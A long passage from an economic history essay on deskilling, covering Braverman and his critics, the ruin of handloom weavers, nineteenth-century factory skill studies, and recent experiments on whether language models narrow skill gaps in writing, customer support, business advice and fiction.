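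Michael Burawoy worked as a machine operator in an American engine factory in the 1970s and described the job in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). The operators treated their piece-rate targets as a game, competing to beat them and using tricks they had worked out themselves, so they worked hard without anybody forcing them. Burawoy objected that Braverman left out the workers' own part in this and could not explain why they cooperated. Braverman had said at the outset that he would study only the work and leave aside workers' attitudes and organisation. This is a gap in his book, but it hardly affects the claim about training, because a willing worker can still be easy to replace.

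*The Degradation of Work?* (1982), a collection edited by Stephen Wood, questioned whether deskilling was a general trend. Managers often have no consistent plan for labour, they may not understand the work well enough to take it over, and new machines call for new skills. In one chapter, Bryn Jones found that British factories organised work on numerically controlled machines in different ways and did not always deskill the operators. This weakens one of Braverman's best examples, although he had said that the technology left open whether to deskill operators.

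Braverman had anticipated the point about new skills. He thought they went to a small number of people, so average skill could rise while most workers' skill fell. He also distrusted the official figures, because American statisticians had counted factory machine operators as semi-skilled largely because they worked with machines, and had counted farm labourers as unskilled even though their work might take years to learn. Other critics accused him of nostalgia for craft work. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) says he had already countered this charge in his introduction. He wrote there that he looked forward to a time when workers would combine a craftsman's satisfaction with modern science.

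The critics seem right that capitalism does not inevitably deskill work. But an owner can still gain from deskilling, and will weigh that gain against the resistance, mistakes and lost goodwill it could cause. The size of the gain depends on which part of the work a machine can do.

### One job and three machines

Suppose a job takes ten hours. Two of those hours need an expert, who earns £30 an hour, and the other eight are routine work that people with little training will do for £12 an hour. The table shows the wage bill under different arrangements, excluding the cost of any machine.

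| Arrangement | Who works | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| One expert does everything | Expert, 10 hours at £30 | £300 |
| The owner splits the work | Expert, 2 hours at £30; routine worker, 8 hours at £12 | £156 |
| (a) A machine does the routine hours | Expert, 2 hours at £30 | £60 |
| (b) A machine does the expert hours | Routine worker, 8 hours at £12 | £96 |
| (c) A machine does all ten hours | Nobody | £0 |

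Splitting the work saves £144, almost half the bill, without any machine. The expert loses eight hours' work, but the owner still needs him.

If a machine does the routine hours, the owner hires only the expert. The routine worker loses the job, and the expert can now complete five orders in the time that one used to take. If a machine does the expert hours, the owner hires only the routine worker. The expert could apply for that job, but it pays £12 an hour. If a machine does everything, both are out of work.

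A machine deskills a job in the Luddites' sense only if it takes over the expert work and leaves the routine work to people. The croppers' shearing frame is the closest match, and the wide frame was similar when hosiers used it for cut-ups. If a machine takes over only the routine work, the remaining job is more skilled, and if it does all the work, no job remains.

On these figures, the deskilling machine saves less than the machine that does the routine hours. An owner who has already split the work would save £60 a job with the deskilling machine and £96 with the other. An owner who still employs one expert for everything would save £204 with the deskilling machine and £240 with the other. The difference is £36 a job in both cases, so if the machines cost the same, the owner needs another reason to choose the deskilling one, such as Ure's dislike of depending on skilled men. At these rates,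 the deskilling machine saves more in wages only once expert work takes up about three of the ten hours.

### What happens to the rates of pay

The example keeps pay at £30 and £12, but a machine that changes who can do a job will also change what the job pays. Autor and Thompson model this in *Expertise*. Unlike Babbage, they assume that the owner cannot split the work, so everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. They argue that handing over a task can be more trouble than doing it. For example, professionals can't easily delegate their travel expense claims, because only they know why they spent the money.

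In the model, tasks run from easy to hard, and a worker who can do a hard task can also do every easier one. Each occupation has a hardest task, at level φ, and machines can do every expert task up to level *I*. Some simple tasks always remain for people. As *I* rises towards φ, machines do more of the occupation's easier expert tasks. Its workers produce more, but no new people qualify for the occupation, so their pay rises. When *I* reaches φ, machines can do all the expert tasks, and anyone can do the work that remains. Pay drops at once to the level that anyone can earn, and employment jumps. Advancing technology can therefore raise skilled workers' pay for years and then suddenly cut it.

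The model assumes that customers buy a lot more when the product gets cheaper. In the worked example, a machine that does the routine hours reduces the labour in each order from ten hours to two, so orders would have to rise fivefold to keep total hours the same. The deskilling machine leaves eight hours, so a 25 per cent rise in orders would be enough. Employment could therefore fall in the first case just because demand did not rise enough, as may have happened to the accounting clerks.

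A more cautious prediction, from an MIT lecture slide, is that pay either falls or stays the same when an occupation loses expert tasks, since the remaining workers are also more productive.

To test the model, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of American jobs from 1977 and 2018. They used a language-processing tool to match tasks that had the same meaning in different words, so they could identify which tasks had disappeared and which were new. File clerks, for instance, had stopped punching data on to cards and started entering it into computers. Autor and Thompson then compared these changes with pay and employment between 1980 and 2018.

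They measured expertise in standard deviations, based on how widely occupations differed in 1980. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 1.8 per cent higher pay and 5.1 per cent lower employment, relative to other occupations. Separately, 10 per cent more tasks went with about 3.3 per cent higher pay and 14 per cent more employment. This helps explain why a job can become more skilled and still employ more people, if it takes on enough new work.

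Since these are correlations, Autor and Thompson also looked for a cause, using routine tasks, which follow explicit rules and are therefore easy to program. Two thirds of the tasks that disappeared were routine, compared with one sixth of the new ones. Routine tasks are not always the easy ones, as the inventory clerks show. They calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost every routine task it had in 1977. Relative to other occupations, pay later rose in those predicted to become more expert and fell in those predicted to become less expert.

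The evidence on employment is weaker. In this second test, the estimated effect was close to zero until Autor and Thompson left out four occupations, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. Employment in all four had collapsed, which they attribute to automation and foreign trade. Dropping inconvenient cases usually makes a result less convincing, but there is some justification here because these jobs look more like the case in which a machine does everything, which the model does not allow for.

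On its own, the change in expertise also accounts for less than 4 per cent of the differences in pay growth between occupations.

The estimates also leave some doubt about the Luddites' claim that skilled workers' pay suffers. Average pay in an occupation can fall because employers pay existing workers less, or because lower-paid newcomers join while existing workers' pay stays the same. Autor and Thompson found signs of both but could not reliably separate them.

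## Did machines deskill work in the nineteenth century?

Cotton handloom weavers are the usual example of workers ruined by a machine. Their average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence (20 shillings) in 1806 to 99 by 1820. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) compares this fall with the pay and number of cotton factory workers, most of whom worked in spinning.

| | 1806 | 1820 |
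|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| People weaving in factories | Few | 11,000 |
| All cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Handloom weaver's weekly pay | 240d | 99d |
| Cotton factory worker's weekly pay | 121d | 124d |

These figures are rough. Hand weavers earned a set rate per piece, so their weekly earnings depended on how long they worked, and they seem to have worked longer as the rates fell. In the best years, before 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings in a four-day week. By the 1830s weavers were working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, for far less, so hourly pay probably fell even more steeply than weekly pay. Much of the evidence comes from weavers who were petitioning Parliament and had a reason to exaggerate, but observers with no sympathy for them described the same decline. According to a parliamentary committee of 1835, a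 week's earnings would have bought 281 pounds of food around 1800, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but only 103 pounds by 1818–25.

### How much of the fall power looms can explain

Britain had few power looms while most of this was happening, about 2,400 in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. They wove no faster than a good hand weaver at that time, though they ran for longer hours. Even if each loom wove twice as much in a week as a weaver at home, the looms of 1820 would have done the work of only about 28,000 people, in a trade that employed 240,000.

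The timing also makes it harder to attribute the fall in hand weavers' pay to power looms. Average pay across the cotton industry dropped from 200d in 1806 to 150d in 1815. Factory pay hardly moved, so nearly all of the drop must have been in hand weavers' pay, which would put it at roughly 165d by 1815. About half of their loss therefore came while power looms were still rare. At Bolton, piece rates for muslin began to fall after 1800, before William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1803.

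Acemoglu and Johnson still treat the weavers as a case of automation displacing labour. The economic historian Robert Allen gives a fuller explanation in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016), beginning with why their pay had been so high. He notes that a weaver and a building labourer in Manchester earned about the same in 1768. From the late 1790s, weavers earned more than labourers for some twenty years, at times two or three times as much, although the work had not become harder. They earned this extra income, which economists call a rent, because machines had made yarn cheap and there were not enough people to weave it.

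The shortage was unlikely to last, because plain weaving was easy to learn and a loom cost little. Acemoglu and Johnson call the weavers skilled artisans in one place, but elsewhere they say the trade had low barriers to entry and needed no great skill. People kept joining it even as pay fell, and the number of hand weavers rose by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820. That influx would have reduced pay even without power looms.

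An end to the shortage would explain why weavers' wages fell to roughly a labourer's wage, but not why they fell so far below it. By the middle of the century, building labourers in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as hand weavers. There were already at least 100,000 power looms by 1833, and over the next few years their effective speed reached about 100 passes of the shuttle a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. Power looms therefore explain the later part of the collapse in wages much better than the part before 1820.

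Allen also argues that factories adopted the power loom because hand weavers were highly paid. Horrocks's loom of 1803 made only 35 passes of the shuttle a minute. It could compete because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day, because women worked it for less than hand weavers earned, and because a second invention, which stiffened the yarn beforehand, let one person mind two looms. Allen calculates that, at the prices of 1800–14, a mill of 100 looms had to run them at about 38 passes a minute to return 15 per cent a year, close to the speed of Horrocks's loom. If hand weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper and the looms would have needed about 64 passes a minute, a speed that manufacturers reached only in 1822.

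Allen uses Irish linen as a comparison. Power looms could weave linen with small changes, but in the 1840s Ulster manufacturers still used hand weavers, who cost about a shilling a day. They switched to power looms in the 1850s, after deaths and emigration during the Famine had pushed wages up. Allen even suggests that without the weavers' good years, nobody might have developed the power loom at all. It seems safer to conclude that the power loom would have been long delayed, since building labourers' wages also rose over the following decades and would eventually have made the machine worth perfecting.

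The weavers' history is better evidence that machines hurt skilled workers' pay than that they deskilled work. Plain weaving needed little training even before the power loom. The power loom also did not remain a way to hire cheaper workers. By 1818 a power-loom weaver earned about 11 shillings (132d), more than a hand weaver earned two years later. Mill owners saved money because each power-loom weaver produced much more cloth.

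### Why Ricardo changed his mind

David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, at first thought machinery could not hurt workers as a class, and in 1819 he told the Commons that it did not reduce the demand for workers. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy*, where he said his opinion had changed considerably.

The history of spinning supported his earlier view. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work around 1700, but only 300 by about 1795, with powered machines. Workers had rioted against spinning machinery in 1779, but Acemoglu and Johnson, following the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, say they didn't try to stop it again, because the growing trade soon employed anyone who lost work. Once machines made yarn cheap, manufacturers wanted far more weaving, which people still did by hand,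 and many former spinners became weavers.

This worked only because nobody had yet mechanised weaving. When power looms arrived, spinning was already largely mechanised and could not take in the weavers in the same way. Cheaper cloth also did little for other trades, because families spent only a small part of their money on clothing.

In the new chapter, Ricardo imagined an employer who spends £13,000 a year supporting workers who produce food and other necessities. One year the employer sets half of them to building a machine instead. His profit is unchanged, but he now owns a machine and has only £5,500 worth of necessities with which to employ people the next year. He is no poorer, but the workers he can no longer support lose their jobs. So a machine could be profitable for its owner and still reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo did not want the government to discourage machinery,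 because he thought capital would then go abroad.

It is less clear what persuaded Ricardo. He had rejected a similar argument from the economist John Barton in 1817, so Acemoglu and Johnson think that events changed his mind. He entered Parliament in 1819 and joined its committee on the Poor Laws, which heard extensive evidence about workers who could not live on their wages. Weavers' protests were at their height, and that August troops broke up a huge reform meeting in Manchester in the Peterloo Massacre. The case is circumstantial, as Acemoglu and Johnson more or less admit. There were few power looms, so much of the distress Ricardo saw must have had other causes, even if it led him to a sound argument. Joel Mokyr and colleagues read his chapter more hopefully, as allowing that higher productivity would raise saving and then the demand for labour in the long run.

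Allen also gives a darker account of spinning. By 1770 the wool industry employed most of the women in the country as spinners, working in their cottages, and the machines ended that work. Many of them lived in farming villages far from the cotton districts, and their husbands' wages as farm labourers were not enough to support a family. In the 1820s the journalist William Cobbett blamed machinery for the decay of a Gloucestershire village whose women had once spun yarn for the blanket makers of Witney. The growth of weaving made up for much more of the lost spinning work in Lancashire than in villages like this one.

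### American goods made by hand and by machine

Skill can be measured much more directly for the United States. In the 1890s Congress ordered the Department of Labor to compare hand and machine production. Its agents recorded, step by step, how factories made hundreds of exactly specified goods, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade calf lace shoes, and then how people had made the same goods by hand. About a quarter of the hand records came from rural shops that still worked by hand. For the rest, the agents tracked down employers and workmen who remembered the hand methods.

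In *De-skilling* (2024), Atack, Margo and Rhode used these records to match 4,398 operations that appeared under both methods, such as cutting out a shoe's sock linings. They sorted 1,703 job titles by the training each needed, with the help of later census classifications. Skilled manual jobs required an apprenticeship or other long training, while semi-skilled jobs required short training or none. They counted an operation as deskilled if semi-skilled workers and labourers did a larger share of it in the factory than in the hand shop.

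This was true of 35.7 per cent of the operations. In most of these (30 per cent of all operations), less skilled workers did the whole of a task that only skilled workers had done before.

Some of these operations used powered machinery in the factory, nearly always driven by steam, and others used none. The table gives the average share of working time that skilled manual workers supplied.

| How the factory did the operation | Skilled share in the hand shop | Skilled share in the factory |
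|---|---|---|
| With powered machinery | 44% | 8% |
| Without it | 42% | 18% |

Skilled workers lost more ground where there was power, but they also lost a lot of ground where there was none.

Comparing the two rows directly could mislead, because owners chose where to install machines. Atack and colleagues therefore used the verbs in the descriptions of the hand work. One member of the team, without looking at the study, sorted the verbs by whether a machine anywhere in the world could have done the task by 1900. Cutting and stitching were classed as possible for a machine, unlike overseeing and finishing. Owners could not affect this classification, but it was a good predictor of where factories used power. On this basis, powered machinery made an operation about ten percentage points more likely to be deskilled. Since 55 per cent of the operations used powered machinery, it accounts for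 5.6 of the 35.7 percentage points, or 16 per cent of the deskilling.

Even that conclusion may be too strong, because the method works only if the verb affects skill solely through machinery. Cutting may be easier than finishing to assign to a less trained worker, whether or not a machine is used.

The division of labour was associated with much more of the deskilling than machinery was. The average worker in a hand shop performed 49 per cent of the operations that went into a product, compared with 9 per cent in a factory. When Atack and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences between the workplaces, the division of labour accounted for 45.6 per cent of the deskilling and the larger scale of production for another 17.2 per cent. Machinery's share dropped to 8 per cent, and its effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They do not claim that the division of labour caused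 the deskilling, because they had no equivalent of the verb test for it.

The result fits the Babbage principle, since an owner who splits up the work can hire less skilled people without buying a machine. But the effects of dividing work and of using machinery are hard to separate. A machine that performs one step needs somebody to work at that step all day, so owners may have divided some of the work because they had machines. If so, part of the 45.6 per cent should be attributed to machinery. Atack and colleagues answer that American manufacturers were already dividing work more finely before steam power spread, as better transport gave them larger markets.

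Some of the coding choices also raise the measured amount of deskilling. Atack and colleagues counted a worker alone in a hand shop as skilled, and they counted every "machine hand", the most common job title in the records, as semi-skilled whatever the machine. The government had picked the most advanced factories, so Atack and colleagues think deskilling was less common in manufacturing as a whole. They also had to leave out operations that existed only in the factory, some of which may have needed new skills.

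### Unskilled men and steam engines in England

Nobody made a comparable survey in England, so economists have inferred skill from the occupations that clergymen wrote in parish registers. *Human Capital Formation from Occupations* (de Pleijt and Weisdorf, 2015) uses the registers of 26 parishes to classify over 30,000 men by skill between 1550 and 1850. The unskilled share rose from 20 per cent in the late sixteenth century to 39 per cent in the early nineteenth.

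Most of the increase consists of men whom the clergy called labourers. The increase might not be real, because early registers gave an occupation for only about one man in eight, and clergymen might have omitted the occupations of the humblest men. To check, de Pleijt and Weisdorf kept only the years in which a parish recorded an occupation for at least 95 per cent of men. The increase was still about 22 percentage points.

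Machines probably had little to do with the rise in the share of men doing unskilled work, which began around 1700, long before there were textile factories. The share rose most in farming parishes, by about 30 percentage points, as large farms absorbed small ones and men who might have had their own land worked for wages instead. In the three industrial parishes it rose by only about 5 points, which could be chance. Two of these, Gedling in Nottinghamshire and Shepshed in Leicestershire, were in framework-knitting country. In Lancashire, the centre of the cotton industry, 11 per cent of men were unskilled in about 1725 and 10 per cent in about 1812, though in neighbouring Cheshire the share doubled from 17 to 34 per cent. De Pleijt and Weisdorf attribute the rise to the move from workshops to factories as well as to changes in farming, but their industrial parishes provide little evidence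 that factories contributed.

A later study, *Human Capital Formation During the First Industrial Revolution* (2020), found evidence against deskilling. De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf classified 2.6 million fathers in the baptism registers of 1813–20 by occupation, and compared 42 English counties by the number of steam engines installed there by 1800. Counties with more engines per person had fewer unskilled men and more engineers, wrights and machine makers.

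Skilled men may have attracted the engines rather than the reverse. To test this, de Pleijt and colleagues used the location of coal-bearing rock, which was there long before the workers. Counties with such rock had more steam engines because the engines burned coal. They estimated that if a county with no engines had acquired as many per head as the West Riding of Yorkshire, the unskilled share of its workers would have been 13 percentage points lower. The average share was 42 per cent. Coal could have encouraged skilled trades in other ways, for example through ironworking, although the result held when they allowed for many other differences between counties.

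Their explanation is that industry was drawing men off the land. They classify farm labourers as unskilled and weavers as lower-skilled, one grade up. A man who left a farm for a weaving shed was therefore recorded as gaining skill, even if the shed had made things worse for a trained craftsman. But engines on the West Riding's scale would have reduced the number of primary schools per head by 64 per cent and left fewer women able to sign their names.

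These two findings are compatible, since England as a whole could have been gaining labourers while the steam counties gained fewer than the rest. But job titles are a poor measure of the change the Luddites described, because a weaver of 1820 gets the same grade as a weaver of 1790, however much the work had changed. Both studies also count only men, when a large part of the complaint was that mill owners replaced men with women and children.

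### What power-loom weavers learned

A job title also does not show what people learned on the job. In *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?* (2011), the economist James Bessen used records of individual weavers to estimate this and found that power-loom weavers learned a great deal. The machine eliminated some of their tasks and the skills they required, but it made skill at the remaining tasks more valuable, and weavers became considerably more skilled as the looms took over more of the work. In *More Machines or Better Machines?* (2008), he had found that weavers' new knowledge, rather than inventions, accounted for much of the labour saved in nineteenth-century cotton weaving.

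This is hard to reconcile with the common picture of the power loom as a machine a child could run. The historian David Landes, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, calculated that by the mid-1820s one boy with two looms could weave up to fifteen times as much as a cottage weaver. Both may be right, because a beginner could have started with little preparation and still needed a long time to become good. Such a job is open to almost anyone, but an owner who dismisses an experienced worker loses output until the replacement has learned. That gives the worker some protection, though less than a legally enforced seven-year apprenticeship did.

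The new skills did not help the old weavers much. They belonged mostly to the women and young people in the mills, and a man who had spent twenty years at a handloom could not sell his experience there.

### When machinery began to favour skill

American factories needed some highly skilled people all along to design, install and repair the machines. Katz and Margo (2014), in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, mention a sewing-machine factory of the 1890s where three of the 57 workers were machinists who made dies and maintained the machinery. They were among the best-paid workers there, at $2.50 a day.

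Katz and Margo describe American manufacturing after 1850 as hollowed out. Between 1850 and 1910 the craftsmen's share of manufacturing jobs fell by 17 percentage points, while the shares of less skilled machine operatives and labourers and of more skilled managers and clerks grew. In the economy as a whole, however, the unskilled share of jobs declined over the same period, because many of the new operatives would otherwise have been farm labourers and the number of professional and managerial jobs was growing. A craftsman could therefore be right that factories were destroying skilled work, even though the average American job was becoming more skilled.

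The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argued in 1998 that the effect of machinery on the demand for skill changed around the end of the nineteenth century. In the workshop, a craftsman made most of the product. In the steam-powered factory, a few mechanics looked after the machines and many operatives fed and tended them, so investing in machinery meant hiring many people with little training. Electric motors then took over much of the lifting and carrying, and in continuous-process industries such as oil refining, materials flowed through the plant with hardly anyone handling them. Firms needed fewer operatives but still needed mechanics, so a firm that bought more machinery tended to want a more skilled workforce. This remained the usual pattern in the twentieth century.

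### Who gained, who lost and how long recovery took

Successful factory owners gained the most. Mechanics and engineers were in demand, buyers got cheaper cloth, and women in the weaving mills earned their own wages, though they worked long hours under close discipline. In Lancashire, according to Allen, the real earnings of building labourers rose steadily between 1770 and 1860, while those of farm labourers changed little.

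The hand weavers lost more than anyone and never recovered. Yet there were between 200,000 and 250,000 of them in the early 1830s. Landes put this down to their obstinate attachment to independence, since by then the factories paid better. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this as part of the reason but point out that most weavers had nowhere to go. The weaving mills employed about 11,000 people in 1820, a large proportion of them women and children, and no other local industry was growing fast enough to take in the rest.

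For workers in general, the date of recovery depends on which wages and prices one uses. Estimates of the growth in average real wages between 1770 and 1833 range from 8 to 40 per cent. Most economic historians now agree that real wages grew little before the 1810s or 1820s and rose steadily from the mid or late 1830s. Cotton factory workers waited longer. Their wages hardly rose between about 1820 and 1850, although they worked in the most inventive industry in the country.

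Acemoglu and Johnson give two reasons for the delay. Early machines mostly took over existing tasks, and industry created few new ones until the railway age began in the 1830s. Workers also had little power to claim a share of the profits, because the law restricted unions and fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. The improvement came too late for many of the workers whose jobs had changed. A weaver who was 20 in 1806, when the pay was still good, was about 50 when average wages began to rise steadily.

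## Do language models let less skilled people do skilled writing and creative work?

Power-loom weavers needed a long time to become good at their work, but someone who has never written a press release can get a competent one from a language model in under a minute. If employers and readers accept such work, the first Luddite claim, that the machine lets cheaper workers do skilled work, also holds for writing.

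Most experiments on this question test only whether language models narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers who already do the kind of work being studied. Few recruit people who lack the usual education. Even the experiments from 2026 used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

### Office writing and customer support

The best-known experiment took place in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, to do two short writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email. For the second task, half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. People from the same occupations graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

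With ChatGPT, the average time fell by 40 per cent, from 27 minutes to 16, and grades rose by 18 per cent. Participants who had done badly on the first task gained one or two points, while those who had done well got the same grades but saved about as much time. The correlation between first and second grades was 0.41 among people working alone and 0.14 among those using ChatGPT, so a person's own writing ability had much less effect on the result when they used ChatGPT.

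The gap narrowed because nearly everyone handed in ChatGPT's writing. A third of the group submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited, and the rest spent about three minutes editing it. People who spent longer got no better grades, and on average the group scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output. This is a doubtful example of cheaper workers doing skilled work. It is closer to the machine in the earlier example that does all ten hours of a ten-hour job. An employer who notices that nobody improves on the raw text has little reason to replace a strong writer with a weak one, and some reason to hire neither.

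Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks suited ChatGPT, because the writing was fairly generic and required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular firm. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who were not using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their jobs, mostly because it lacked knowledge of their own customers and products. That limit matters less now because current models can search the web and read a company's files, whereas GPT-3.5 could not look anything up.

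*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) reports the final results of the customer-support study described earlier, in which an AI assistant suggested replies during chats and helped novices most. The less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. This is probably because the assistant passed on the better agents' methods. Taylor's managers had to time and question workers to collect such knowledge, but the assistant could learn it from records of the agents' chats.

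Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found a more serious problem among the best workers. They ran a randomised experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, with an assistant for customer service agents that Alibaba had built in 2023 on its Qwen models. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, which the agent could send, change or ignore. On average, chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before.

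Agents with low ratings before the experiment gained the most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back for more help. Taobao's agents handle several chats at once, and when the best ones used the assistant, they spent longer away from each conversation and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues suggest that the tool disrupted a routine that already worked. The gap between agents therefore narrowed partly because good agents got worse, which doesn't benefit an employer.

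### People with less education

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, came closer to testing the Luddite complaint. In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had finished school but had either never started a degree or similar course or completed less than half of one. Everyone received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, read several documents, and wrote a reply that explained the cause and proposed a solution. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

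The table gives average scores in standard deviations, counting the less educated people who worked alone as zero.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |

The assistant cut the gap between the groups by three quarters, from 0.55 to 0.14. Less educated people with the assistant did far better than more educated people without it. But an employer can give the assistant to either group, and when both groups had it, the more educated still did slightly better, partly because they wrote more detailed prompts. The employer has to decide whether that small advantage is worth a higher wage, a calculation Babbage would have recognised. For many routine replies, the employer would choose the cheaper worker.

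The task took about 20 minutes and needed no specialist knowledge. A recent experiment tested patent drafting, which does need it. David Autor, the economist whose work on expertise was discussed earlier, and six Google researchers followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months, though only 91 completed every stage. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that an AI assistant improved the drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than their seniors, according to a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026).

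The lawyers then reviewed a patent without AI. Seniors who had been using the assistant did better than seniors who had not, but there was no average difference among the juniors. In *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor warns young professionals to beware of "the illusion of competence". The evidence about juniors is thin, because only 24 of them took this last test and just seven had worked without the assistant. Google also paid for the experiment and supplied the tool. Still, the experiment suggests that a junior lawyer can produce a better draft with the assistant without becoming better at judging one.

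### When the user has to judge the advice

In Kenya, a language model widened the gap between strong and weak performers. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small business owners in 2023. Half could ask a GPT-4-based business adviser questions through WhatsApp, and the rest got a standard training guide. The researchers then tracked the owners' reported sales and profits.

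The adviser made no clear difference on average. But access to it reduced sales and profits by nearly 10 per cent for owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median, and seems to have raised them by about 15 per cent for the rest. The gain could more easily be due to chance than the loss.

Strong and weak owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, reports that weak owners tended to follow generic suggestions to cut prices and spend more on advertising, which reduced their margins without bringing in enough new customers. Strong owners picked suggestions that suited their business. For example, an internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

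The explanation is less certain than the result. An earlier draft, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), attributed the weak owners' losses to asking for help with harder problems. The later explanation fits the examples better, because cutting prices is easy and often a mistake.

A support agent who sends a mediocre suggestion wastes a few minutes, and a participant in Noy and Zhang's experiment could hand in whatever ChatGPT wrote. The Kenyan owners had to choose from a mixture of good and bad advice, and a bad choice cost them money. Crowston and Bolici describe this difference more generally in *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*. A person using a language model writes a prompt, evaluates the answer and perhaps edits it. If the system supplies the prompt and the answer is easy to check and needs little editing, experts have no chance to use their expertise, and the tool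 narrows the gap between them and novices. If any of these steps takes knowledge, experts are likely to gain more.

This explains most of the results. Management consultants who used GPT-4 to develop product ideas, a task chosen to suit the model, improved by 43 per cent if they had started in the lower half and 17 per cent if in the upper half. But at a university debating competition, the more able participants gained more from AI, according to Cruces and colleagues' review of other experiments. Debaters have to decide which arguments will work against a particular opponent. The Alibaba experiment fits less well, because the best agents were free to ignore the suggestions and did worse anyway.

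The need for judgement also depends on the model. The Kenyan adviser had only the information that owners typed into WhatsApp. Otis and colleagues suggest that a tool with access to a business's accounts could filter out advice that does not suit the business. If a newer model did this reliably, owners would have much less judging to do, and weak owners should stop losing money. This is only a prediction, but it is a reason not to treat the 2023 result as a permanent limit on what weak performers can gain.

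### Short stories with GPT-4

Even readers may find it hard to explain what makes a work of fiction good. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people, not selected for creative ability, to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence opening idea, and a third could ask for up to five. The participants wrote the stories themselves, and 600 other people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had received help.

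Doshi and Hauser measured creativity by asking each participant, before writing, to name ten words as different from each other as possible. When low scorers could get up to five ideas from a language model, their stories became 10.7 per cent more novel, and readers rated them up to 26.6 per cent better written and 22.6 per cent more enjoyable. This put them level with the high scorers, whose stories did well in every group and hardly changed. But the test measures how widely people associate words, so the result doesn't show how a poor prose writer would compare with a good one.

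The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser used software to measure how close each story was in meaning to the average of the others in its group. A single GPT-4 idea raised this similarity by about a tenth of the gap between the lowest and highest scores among people writing alone, and five ideas raised it by slightly less. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the ideas but readers end up with less variety. The effect was modest, and all the ideas came from one model, though writers outside the study also tend to use the same few popular models.

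*Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a more recent story experiment, similarly found that the more of the creative work people left to AI, the more their stories moved away from personal experience and towards popular genres such as fantasy, crime and science fiction. But individual stories also mixed more genres, with an average of 4.07 when AI did the most work and 3.45 when people wrote without it.

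### Trained writers against tuned models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared language models with professional writers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They hired 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each passage of up to 450 words, the writer got a detailed summary of the content, a description of the author's style and 20 sample excerpts. The writers had no time limit and earned $75 a passage.

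The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. For a second test, they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Readers then compared a human passage with a model's without knowing which was which. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

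The table gives the estimated share of comparisons in which readers chose the model's passage. The first row converts the published odds ratios into percentages.

| | Trained writers: closer to the author's style | Trained writers: better written | General readers: closer to the author's style | General readers: better written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with instructions only | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
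| GPT-4o tuned on the author's books | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

The trained writers clearly preferred each other's work to the ordinary models' work, but the public thought the models wrote slightly better. After tuning, both groups preferred the model. Each tuned model produced only one passage per author, so nobody chose its best attempt. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times*, in which 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI's writing. The first row is the most likely to be out of date because its models are from 2024.

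The tuned model had a large advantage, because it had trained on everything the author had published, while the human imitators worked from 20 excerpts. The content of each passage also came from the author's own work, so neither side had to decide what to write about. In Braverman's terms, the experiment tested execution but not conception. It shows that a model can supply much of the prose skill that a writing programme teaches, but not that it lets someone without ideas write a good novel.

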